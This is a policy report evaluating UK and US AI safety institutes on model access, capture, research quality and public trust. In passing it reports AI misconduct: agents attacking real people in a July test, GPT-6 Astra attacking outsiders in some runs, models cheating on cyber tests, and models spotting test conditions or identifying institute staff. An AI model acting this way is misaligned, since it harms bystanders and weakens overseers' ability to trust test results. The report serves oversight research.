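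On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

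That remark is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra unless the Americans had finished reviewing it in time for the British to test it before launch. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the story broke. Some newspapers attributed this to the White House request, but Anthropic gave no public explanation beyond saying who had the model.

The timing was awkward for Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI safety worldwide. An unnamed British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the US had made the request, in a report that appeared in Business Standard. Publicly, the government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US and both companies.

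On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) explained that developers could now give the institute early access without falling out with the administration. They had no duty to do so. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. He confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, but warned that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

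Narayan's lobbying may not have been the only reason. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) noted that Trump's new AI task force had told developers that same week to report security incidents, so the administration may have become friendlier to safety work in general.

### What the gap can tell a reviewer

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between newspaper reports on 24 September and 11 October. The American request must have begun some time before Politico heard of it, and counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to any other model, so the official count of affected models might be one.

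The episode shows that a change in access tells us little about an institute's work. The British testers' access depended on a company's willingness, Washington's permission and a minister's efforts, and nobody suggested that their competence had fallen in September or risen in October. Even a long record of good access might reflect only friendly relations between two governments.

A running total of tested models would not show this episode, because the total rose when the institute added GPT-6 Astra in the same month that it missed Mythos 5.1. A share would be more informative. The institute is known to have tested one of the five September models discussed here before release, or 20 per cent.

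De Zoete's defence is somewhat convincing for Sol and Luna, which are cheaper relatives of Astra that OpenAI rates a level lower for cyber ability. The institute had tested Astra, so it probably had less to learn from them. The defence doesn't work for Mythos 5.1, a powerful model with relaxed safeguards. It would help if the institute published its own list of the models it considered important, before knowing whether it would get access to them, and later reported how many it had tested and for how long.

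Differences in refusal rates between OpenAI's models are poor evidence of the effect of British testing. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 per cent of OpenAI's hostile prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-6 Sol 85.8 per cent and GPT-6 Luna 73.8 per cent. The British tested Astra before release, and the White House reportedly wanted the other two withheld from them. But the published British test of Astra examined whether the model stayed within its task, not whether it refused biological requests. Astra is also a more capable model, and OpenAI put more effort into protecting it.

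The gap has other limits as a comparison. It involved only a handful of models. American reviewers may have found the same problems the British would have found, in which case the comparison is between testing by one government and testing by two. Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna had already launched by the time the story broke, so the institute had lost time and special access but could presumably still try them as any customer could.

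The gap could still help answer the narrower question of what others miss. If the institute fully tested Opus 5.5 once access returned, any serious weakness it found would have survived the company's own testing, any American review and several weeks of public use. That would measure almost directly what reviewers normally have to guess. Anthropic would have to say which of the weaknesses it already knew about, ideally from a list it sealed beforehand. Three or four models would be too few to support an average, but finding several grave flaws in each of them, or none in any, would still be informative.

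### Does cooperation lead to capture?

All this access depends on the companies' consent, and some critics think this gives the companies too much say. They worry about capture, in which a public body drifts towards serving the industry it examines. This can happen without bribery, because an institute that needs access to the next model has a reason to avoid annoying its developer. Its staff might avoid certain subjects, soften a public report or leave out a result, and each choice would seem reasonable at the time.

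The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) makes an early version of the argument. It draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society, held between January and April 2024. It concludes that testing was voluntary and at the companies' discretion. Testers without an existing relationship with a company had limited access, and the policies then on offer let companies choose which tests to run. Interviewees also reported that results did not always change company practice or release decisions.

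The research dates from when the UK institute was a few months old, and much of it concerned tests that companies ran or paid for. The institute's record since then only partly supports the worry. Companies still choose which model to share and when, but the institute designed its own test of GPT-6 Astra, on a subject that embarrassed the industry, and OpenAI published the result.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon after the institute wrote about unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. The simpler explanation is that no organisation outside the US had the model, though a critic could read the decision as punishment. The institute did not go quiet to protect its restored access. On 23 October, 12 days after the Telegraph's report, AISI (2026) published a further analysis of Mythos 5's conduct in the July testing incident, which Anthropic has also analysed.

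The American record is harder to defend. American developers have signed agreements that keep results confidential, while the US institute publishes assessments of named Chinese models. National policy could explain this difference as well as industry capture could. In either case, the institute publishes more about the weaknesses of companies that don't cooperate with it than of those that do.

Capture is hard to detect from outside because it mainly causes an institute to keep quiet. A reviewer with security clearance could compare the confidential reports an institute sends to companies with the published versions, and ask who requested each cut. Cuts that protect the public from a dangerous method are easy to justify, but a pattern of cuts that protect a company's reputation would be evidence of capture.

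Defenders of the voluntary system reply that cooperation brings knowledge that compulsion might not. In the biological tests of 2025, for example, a law could have required OpenAI to hand over GPT-5, but it is harder to write a law that makes engineers explain every week why an attack worked. Under a legal order, a company's lawyers might make sure that inspectors got only what the order listed. Even willing partners differ greatly in how much access they give. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with an older model, whereas the UK institute learned what Astra suspected about its surroundings by reading its reasoning.

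Regulators can have legal powers and still cooperate closely with companies, as bank supervisors do in their regular, candid conversations with banks. But close cooperation can spoil a test, because a developer that knows the test too well can train its model to pass. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to seeing an exam paper in advance and suggested that governments keep some tests confidential.

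It also called for regulators to have the power to block unsafe releases. But when it ranked the uses of model tests by how practical they were in 2024, it put mandatory testing before release last, behind exploring risks and investigating particular companies. So even critics of the voluntary system doubted that the tests were ready to decide which products could go on sale.

A British law might not have prevented the September gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a British order to share their models and an American request not to. The EU may soon offer better evidence on whether legal requirements make companies less open, because its AI Office now has legal powers over the same developers that share models with the UK voluntarily. If OpenAI's engineers tell the office as much about their next model as they tell the British, the case for relying on voluntary cooperation will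 be much weaker.

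## Is the research good, and who uses it?

When a company fixes a model or a minister issues a warning because of an institute's test, they rely on the test being right. The quality of an institute's research therefore also affects its influence on companies and ministers. Research quality is easy to mismeasure, because an institute can publish a lot of weak work or do good work that nobody uses.

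### What the institutes have published

About 26 of the roughly 40 posts on AISI's blog from January to late October 2026 report a study or test, and four release or explain a tool. The institute has released about a dozen tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) since 2024. They include its testing software Inspect (May 2024), the ControlArena library for experiments on containing untrustworthy models (October 2025), and SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of the sealed environments testers run them in (March 2026).

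The US institute has far fewer staff and a shorter list of publications. Besides model tests, NIST lists a 2026 report on the statistics of testing and another on how organisations monitor AI systems after release.

Tests of named models are easier to compare. The two institutes have published at least 13 such reports.

| Published | Models tested | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Both |
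| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Both |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | US |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Opus 4.5 | UK |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | US |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | UK |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | UK |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Both |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 | US |
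| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | UK |

The count depends heavily on what each institute chooses to publish. The UK institute kept testing models but posted no report of this kind in the 11 months before late November 2025. The US institute has issued five reports since it was first renamed, all on Chinese models.

Other institutes do useful work that would score badly on a count like this. Japan's institute published guides to safety testing and red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) in September 2024. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in a joint exercise on testing agents, published in July 2025. For a bank that uses agents, those problems are probably much more immediate than bioweapons.

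### Peer review, replication and citations

Peer review and replication are two of the usual ways scientists judge research, and each only partly suits the institutes' work. In peer review, a journal sends a manuscript to a few outside specialists before deciding whether to accept it. They can spot a badly chosen control group or an inflated conclusion, but they rarely rerun the experiment. Replication means repeating a study with new data, ideally by a different team. It is a stronger check, but confidentiality usually rules it out for tests of unreleased models.

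Citations show whether other researchers took notice. Raw counts are unfair, because biologists cite more papers than mathematicians do and old papers have had longer to collect citations. Field-weighted citation impact (FWCI) corrects for this by dividing each paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, type and year, and then averaging the results:

FWCI = (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ) ÷ n

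Here c is the number of citations a paper received, e is the number expected for a paper of its kind, and n is the number of papers. A score of 1 is the world average. Suppose an institute publishes three papers, which receive 36, 5 and 2 citations when 12, 10 and 8 were expected. Their ratios are 3, 0.5 and 0.25, so the institute's FWCI is 1.25. The institute appears to be 25 per cent better than average, although two of its three papers were cited much less than expected.

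The measure is also slow. Scopus, the citation database that popularised it, counts citations in the year of publication and the three years after. For a paper published in December 2025, counting ends in 2028, by which time developers will have replaced every model in the paper several times. Early scores are unstable because they rest on few citations. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the UK institute's paper in *Science*, had 12 citations in an undated count. If similar papers had averaged three citations by then, its score would be 4, and if they had averaged one, it would be 12.

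A citation database also leaves out most of what the institutes produce, such as blog posts, software and private reports to developers. FWCI might be worth calculating for the UK institute in 2029 as a check on its academic papers, but it would be a poor guide to how good its model tests are.

### The persuasion study in *Science*

That paper shows what the institute can do when it works at an academic pace. It first appeared in July 2025 as a preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The team, which included researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues.

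The researchers told the model which side to argue and picked one of eight strategies at random, such as telling stories or supplying facts. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

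The model was most persuasive when it supplied facts, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when researchers simply told it to be as persuasive as it could. A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people had feared would make models persuasive, added less than one point. Model size mattered only moderately. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after training. A simple method of choosing the most persuasive reply from several drafts raised one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with one of those versions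 of GPT-4o, so a government that watched only the largest models would miss such improvements in small ones.

Persuasive models were also less accurate. The researchers used AI to rate 466,769 claims and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the model was told to use facts. Telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

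The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is strong by ordinary scientific standards. The team registered its plans in advance, assigned participants to conditions at random and released its code and materials. But the participants were paid volunteers in an online survey, and the team doubted whether people would sit through such arguments in ordinary life.

Four of the same researchers then tested whether changing what people think also changes what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) came out in April 2026, four months after the *Science* paper, and reports two more experiments with 14,779 people. In these, the model tried to persuade people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

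The result on opinions held up, but the versions of the model that changed opinions most did not win the most petition signatures. Arguing with facts was the least effective of eight strategies on petitions, adding 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the techniques added 23.7. The researchers concluded that findings based on attitudes "may generalize poorly to behaviour".

They are probably right, although the evidence that the two effects are unrelated is weaker than it looks. They found a correlation of 0.05 across only 15 versions of the conversation, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The reversed ranking of the facts strategy is more convincing evidence.

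The institute deserves credit because its own researchers published this so soon. But the correction won't show up in the *Science* study's citation count, because every paper that cites the study to qualify it also raises the count.

### Two estimates of how far behind DeepSeek is

Model tests come out too quickly for journals to review, so checking them depends more on replication. Two institutes have come close to replicating each other's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. CAISI (2026), as the US institute was then called, estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

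The American testers took some sensible precautions. They chose their benchmarks before seeing the results, included two that were not public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that they were running the model properly. To combine the benchmarks, they used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)). On the published scale, each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times higher.

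A single score for ability leaves out differences between skills, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the American models in mathematics, but scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 per cent on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model on cyber tasks alone and estimated that it and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind. The American estimate falls just outside that range. The near agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the US institute averaged results across five subjects and the UK institute tested only one. In a proper replication, each institute would run the other's tasks.

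### A trend that can be scored

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5 per cent of the time in late 2023 and over 40 per cent of the time by mid-2025. Success on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although the institute had seen no model try to do this unprompted. The report also found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social contact.

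Models outscored PhD-level experts on the institute's biology questions by up to 60 per cent in relative terms. The experts scored only 38 per cent, so the best model score was about 61 per cent, which is impressive but still means nearly four in ten answers were wrong.

The questions are private, but outsiders can check the institute's trends against what happened next. The institute measures cyber skill by a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. By May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* appeared, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

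It seems fair to score the trend as a prediction, although the institute warned that it was not one and the Trends Report had called eight months an "estimated upper bound". The institute wrote that it tracks the trend to help governments prepare, and nobody can prepare using a trend without assuming that it will continue for a while.

Suppose the best model in November 2025 could handle 60-minute tasks. An eight-month doubling time would predict 101 minutes six months later, and a 4.7-month doubling time would predict 145. If the best model then managed 240 minutes, the slower trend was too low by 1.25 doublings and the faster one by 0.7. The starting and final figures are invented, but a reviewer could work out real ones for each new model and average the misses. So far the institute's misses have all been underestimates of progress, which are worse than overestimates for a body founded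 to minimise surprise.

Some of the revision may have come from the method, since the institute fitted the 4.7-month trend only to models released since late 2024, while the chart with the eight-month figure also covers the slower progress of 2023. Lyptus Research, a private safety firm, found a similar difference, with a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

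The institute tested how much its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This shows that the line fitted past results well, but it can't show that the next model would fall on the line, and the next two models did not.

Other groups were getting similar results. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Agreement between three groups suggests that the institute was measuring something real, though all three used METR's method, so any flaws in it would affect all their estimates. Citations take years to accumulate, which is too slow for judging research in a field where careful estimates go out of date within months.

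The institute was also running out of hard tasks. Only six in the set took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The institute promised harder tests, but by December two OpenAI models had beaten its new, harder network.

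### Who uses Inspect?

Inspect lets researchers set tasks for a model, run them repeatedly and keep a full record. Apollo Research, the private firm that had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, retired its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect. AISI quotes Apollo as saying that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". This is unusually good evidence because it includes an estimate of the work Apollo would otherwise have had to do. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments have also adopted Inspect.

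These examples come from the institute's own announcement, for which it naturally chose satisfied users. The US institute, CAISI, is a more independent source. It reported using Inspect's built-in agent to run its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Download figures are much larger by comparison, but they don't show how many people use the software. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai*, an undated page from 2026, lists 115.5 million downloads in total and 3.7 million in the previous 30 days. There are far fewer AI testers than that. Many organisations use automated systems that install a fresh copy of the software every time someone changes the code, so a single busy team can generate thousands of downloads a week. Another team may download one copy and share it among 50 people. PyPI, the public library that distributes Python software, doesn't display download counts, partly because they are "highly inaccurate",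 according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*.

Counting the people who improve the software is more informative. The AI Security Institute reported over 50 contributors in November 2024 and more than 240 by June 2026. But a few of them do much of the work. An older snapshot, Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, lists 155 people who had proposed changes to the code. Two accounts that appear to belong to JJ Allaire, Inspect's creator, had made 655 of the 1,613 proposals. A reviewer should ask how well Inspect would be maintained without him.

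A reviewer could measure adoption better by collecting every model test that major companies, institutes and non-profits published in a year, and recording the software each one used. This would give Inspect's share of serious testing, which a download total can't show. It would miss confidential tests, so a short survey of testers would have to cover those. The survey could also ask what testers would have used if Inspect didn't exist.

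Wide use doesn't guarantee good results. Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, maintains Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact gathered detailed feedback from six staff at the UK institute and two at the US institute. Users didn't fully trust the tests and wasted time repeating one another's checks. Some tests crashed, and others failed without anyone noticing, for example when a model scored points without doing the task. A mistake in shared software is worse than one in a single team's private code, because everyone who uses the software gets the same wrong answer and their results seem to confirm one another.

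Arcadia had asked for enough money for the equivalent of three full-time staff that autumn, but the UK institute's budget covered 1.2. Individual donors then promised the $50,000 Arcadia needed. The collection of tests has since grown from about 90 to over 200, so there is much more to maintain. Keeping the tests reliable would be cheap for a government that presents Inspect as one of its successes.

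### Do the tests predict what happens outside the laboratory?

Even a perfectly run test may be a poor guide to the real world. Most of the institutes' cyber tests use networks that nobody is defending, which makes attacks easier than they would be against a bank. Other conditions, such as a limit of 2.5 million tokens, make models look weaker than they are, because criminals can use more. The UK institute has allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks, and adding more was still improving the results at that level.

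At least one model besides GPT-6 Astra has picked up clues that it was in a test. In April 2026 AISI described how an agent in one of its sealed environments worked out which organisation was running it, identified a member of staff and pieced together some of the institute's recent research. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of cyber skill. A high score might therefore mean that a model has the skill, or only that it found a way round the task.

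The July incident, in which the institute's agents acted against real people, allowed a rare comparison between what a model says and what it does. When the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A questionnaire about the model's values would have falsely reassured testers. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know whether they had become safer or only more likely to suspect a test.

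The institutes acknowledge the problem. The UK institute calls its tests "an imperfect measure" of AI's real-world impact and is adding active defences to its simulated networks. Its researchers read the full records of what agents did as well as the scores. In chemistry and biology, they have gone further and shown that laboratory instructions written by a model can work in a real laboratory. Studies that compare novices working with and without a model's help come even closer to answering the question ministers care about, but they are slow and expensive.

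The US institute has worked on a narrower problem. In its report on statistics, NIST argued that testers should state the statistical model they use to interpret scores. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a score of 80 per cent applies only to the 200 questions in the test or to all questions of that kind. Stating the model would make results easier to compare, but it wouldn't show whether the questions resemble what an attacker would do.

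To learn how well laboratory results predict real misuse, researchers have to look at AI in use. The UK institute analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents to see what work people were giving the agents. It could study misuse in a similar way by recording which kinds it expects before a model's release, then asking developers and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) a year later which of them had occurred. Such a forecast could be publicly proved wrong, as the cyber trend was, and after a few years reviewers would know how far to trust laboratory results.

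## Do the institutes raise public trust?

Very few people will read an institute's research or hear about most of its tests. Governments still expect the institutes to raise public trust in AI, mainly because they think trust will get more people to use it.

### From safety to trust to adoption

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, said in an interview with CSIS, a Washington think tank, that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". CSIS compared safety work to a car's brakes, which slow the car down but also make people willing to drive fast.

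British ministers have made much the same argument. In February, Narayan said that Britain would capture the opportunity of AI only if people "adopt it with trust", and he put the institute first among the building blocks of that trust, according to the uncorrected transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The same month, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, he called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that research funded through the institute directly addressed it.

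Not every minister gives the institute the job of raising public trust. Kendall (2026), then the technology secretary, agreed in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* that trust is "absolutely critical to adoption". She offered support for private firms that check AI products, including an £11 million fund, but did not mention the institute.

CSIS suggested that an institute might build trust if AI companies could tell customers that a model had passed its tests. Carmakers already advertise the five-star ratings that the US road safety agency gives new cars after crash-testing them. But the AI institutes have no pass mark, and by December 2025 the UK institute had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, which companies would not want to advertise.

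Some evidence suggests that trust in AI and use of it go together. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults in mid-2025 for the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*. Helen Margetts, a guest author of the report, said in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action* that enthusiasm for AI was strongly related to trust in public institutions to manage it. But this is a correlation, and using AI may make people trust it. Regular users were also more often young, male and well paid, so trust, use and enthusiasm could all have other causes.

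More people in the US are using AI, but their opinion of it hasn't improved. The share of adults who never used it in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). A few months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use was rising while opinions were getting worse. Distrust may have slowed adoption, but it clearly hasn't stopped it.

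The reasons people give for avoiding AI also weaken the official argument. In the Public Engagement Survey, which DSIT (2026) ran between November 2025 and March 2026, 44 per cent of non-users who answered online said they preferred to do things without AI. About a third worried about privacy or security, and 31 per cent about accuracy. The institutes mostly test whether AI models could help people with weapons or cyber attacks, and whether humans could lose control of them. Even perfect results on these tests would not show whether a chatbot answers a tax question correctly.

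### What the surveys measure

"Public trust" could mean trust in AI, in the government to manage AI, or in the institute itself. People can hardly trust an institute they have never heard of. Pollsters have asked about AI many times, about government less often, and about the institutes hardly ever.

American pollsters have asked about AI and politicians' handling of it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the wording of the answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five other surveys, all using random samples. For the UK, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a poll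 for the charity Nesta. The table shortens the questions.

| What it measures | Source | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to AI | Labow | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64%, about a quarter, 8% |
| Attitude to AI | Roser, on Pew | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Are you more concerned than excited, equally both, or more excited? | 52%, 37%, 9% |
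| Attitude to AI | Roser, on Quinnipiac | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55%, 34% |
| Attitude to AI | DSIT | 30,698 UK adults, winter 2025–26 | What are the risks of AI? | Inaccurate information 74%, privacy and security 69%, lost jobs 63% |
| Trust in government | Labow | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | Do you approve of how President Trump is dealing with AI? | 31% approve |
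| Trust in government | Horton | Over 2,000 UK adults, 2025 | Do you trust the public sector to use AI responsibly? | 40% do |

None of the first four questions is quite about trust. Someone can rely on a chatbot every day and still think that companies are developing AI too fast. The wording also affects the answers. Roser found that many people choose a middle option when pollsters offer one. In the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offer one, only 9 per cent give a positive answer, compared with 34 per cent in Quinnipiac's. A difference between trust figures from two surveys is therefore not enough to show a trend.

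Questions about government have a different weakness, because people may be judging a politician. The Autonomy Institute's *Polling* (2025) found that 35 per cent of 1,072 British adults trusted Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to ensure that AI was used for social good. A new prime minister could change that figure even if AI policy stayed the same.

A January 2025 poll did name an institute. AIPI (2025), an American advocacy group, told people that NIST housed the US AI Safety Institute and was short of money, then asked about a proposed foundation to support its work. The question measures support for funding, but it can't measure awareness of the institute because the pollsters had just told everyone that it existed. Pollsters in Japan, South Korea, Canada or Australia may have asked about their own institutes, but none of the American and British surveys in the table did.

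People seem to want something like an institute. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That figure does not measure how well any existing body does the job.

The cheapest improvement would be to add the institute to a question DSIT has already asked, about how far people trust various sources to give accurate information about science and technology. Three-quarters had at least a fair amount of trust in university scientists, but only 38 per cent in ministers and MPs. The UK institute employs scientists, but ministers often announce its results, so it would be useful to know which group the public associates it with. Officials would also learn far more about trust from this question than from DSIT's online-harm indicator.

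### Why a change in the numbers proves little

A survey showing that trust has risen does not by itself show that an institute raised it. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. The US institute existed throughout, so anyone who credits it with the improvement should presumably also blame it for the decline, and it seems unlikely to have caused either.

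The timing of changes in public opinion is weak evidence of whether the institutes raise trust. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years, before the institutes had done any work. Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021 and later changed the wording, which could account for some of the rise.

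Events unrelated to an institute's performance also change public opinion. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, which ended on 20 September 2026. In it, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. That summer OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked another company, and in September an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears for humanity's survival. These events may have contributed to the rise, but if the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three points.

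An institute's own effect would probably be much smaller than that. If one adult in ten has heard of the UK institute, and its work raises their trust in AI by five points, the national figure would rise by half a point. To detect that reliably, pollsters would need about 150,000 people in each of two surveys, roughly five times as many as in DSIT's large survey. That survey is also in its first year, so it has no trend to examine yet.

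### Should an institute want more trust?

Even if an institute could prove that it had raised trust, this might not be an achievement. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes the trust people give from the trustworthiness of the person or body they are judging. She judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability at a particular task. She argues that it makes no sense to want more trust in general, because trusting the untrustworthy is a mistake. The foreword to the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a survey report updated in 2024, similarly calls for "justified trust" in AI.

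Much of what an honest institute finds is alarming. Someone who became more worried about AI after reading that two OpenAI models had taken over the UK institute's hardest simulated network was responding sensibly. If ministers judged the institute by public trust in AI, they would mark it down for telling the truth, and its staff would have a reason to withhold the next bad result. Trust might also rise in a year when models became more dangerous, because nobody published anything frightening.

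A frank report may also lower trust in AI while raising trust in the institute. The institute's account of the July incident, when AI agents in one of its own tests attacked real people, is harder to judge because it is evidence of both honesty and poor containment. After reading it, a sensible reader might trust the institute's reports more but its assurances about its own tests less.

An institute needs some public trust, because people are unlikely to heed warnings from a body they don't believe. That is a good reason to measure trust in the institute, but it doesn't justify judging the institute by how much the public trusts AI.

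A better indicator would be whether public belief follows the evidence. Pollsters could ask about something the institute has tested, such as whether a determined person can still get round the safety rules of the leading AI models. According to the institute's published results, the answer is yes. The share of people who answer yes should fall if developers build safeguards that the institute's testers can't break, and rise again if testers then find a new weakness.

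Many of the questions pollsters ask now would not work for this indicator. Roser quotes one about whether future AI could "threaten human survival", which worried 73 per cent of Americans in September. No test result can show whether 73 per cent is too many or too few. The indicator would also depend on the tests being right, because the public would score well for believing an institute's mistake.

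### An experiment with three sources

A survey experiment could show whether an institute's name helps people follow the evidence. Researchers would show a test result to a large sample of people and randomly assign each person to see it attributed to the institute, to the company that built the model, or to no source. That week's news would affect all the groups alike, which removes the main problem with ordinary polls.

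The researchers should vary the reported result as well as its source. If people saw only good news, those who saw the institute's name might worry less simply because official names are soothing.

Researchers could use real results from the UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra, which attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs under one set of instructions and 2 of 500 under a stricter set. OpenAI published both figures, so researchers could truthfully say that either the company or the institute had reported them. People would rate from 0 to 100 how worried they were that the model would attack outsiders. Each figure is misleading without the other, so everyone would have to see the full result afterwards. The averages below are invented.

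| Source named | Saw "2 of 500" | Saw "60 of 499" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 58 | 10 |
| The company | 49 | 65 | 16 |
| The institute | 40 | 62 | 22 |

In this example, people ignore the company's good news but believe its bad news, which is reasonable because a company has little motive to exaggerate its product's faults. Good news is more believable with the institute's name on it. The name barely changes average worry across both results, which is 53 with no source and 51 with the institute, so a researcher who looked only at whether the institute calmed people would find almost no effect. The measure that matters is the gap in worry between good and bad results, which the institute's name more than doubles.

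If people's ratings vary by about 25 points around the average, which is plausible on such a scale, the researchers would need about 4,700 people to reliably detect a five-point difference between two gaps. The government already pays for surveys well above that size.

Researchers could improve the study by asking people, before showing them any results, whether they had heard of the institute and of an invented body, to see how many claim to know one that doesn't exist. They could also attribute some results to the institute's scientists and others to a minister, since DSIT found a difference in trust between the two, and ask the same people again a month later to see whether the effect lasts.

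In the US, evaluators should compare supporters of different parties. Labow reports that 39 per cent of Americans trust neither party to do a good job on AI. Some people may treat a finding from a government institute as the president's opinion, in which case the institute's name could shrink the gap instead of widening it.

The experiment would measure how people react to a result they are shown, but most people never see one. It also can't show that the institute deserves to be believed, because a careless institute with a good reputation could get the same findings. The UK institute has researchers who could design such a study very well, since they have already run persuasion experiments on tens of thousands of people, but it would be better to pay someone else to find out whether the public believes the institute.

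## Does cooperation between institutes produce results?

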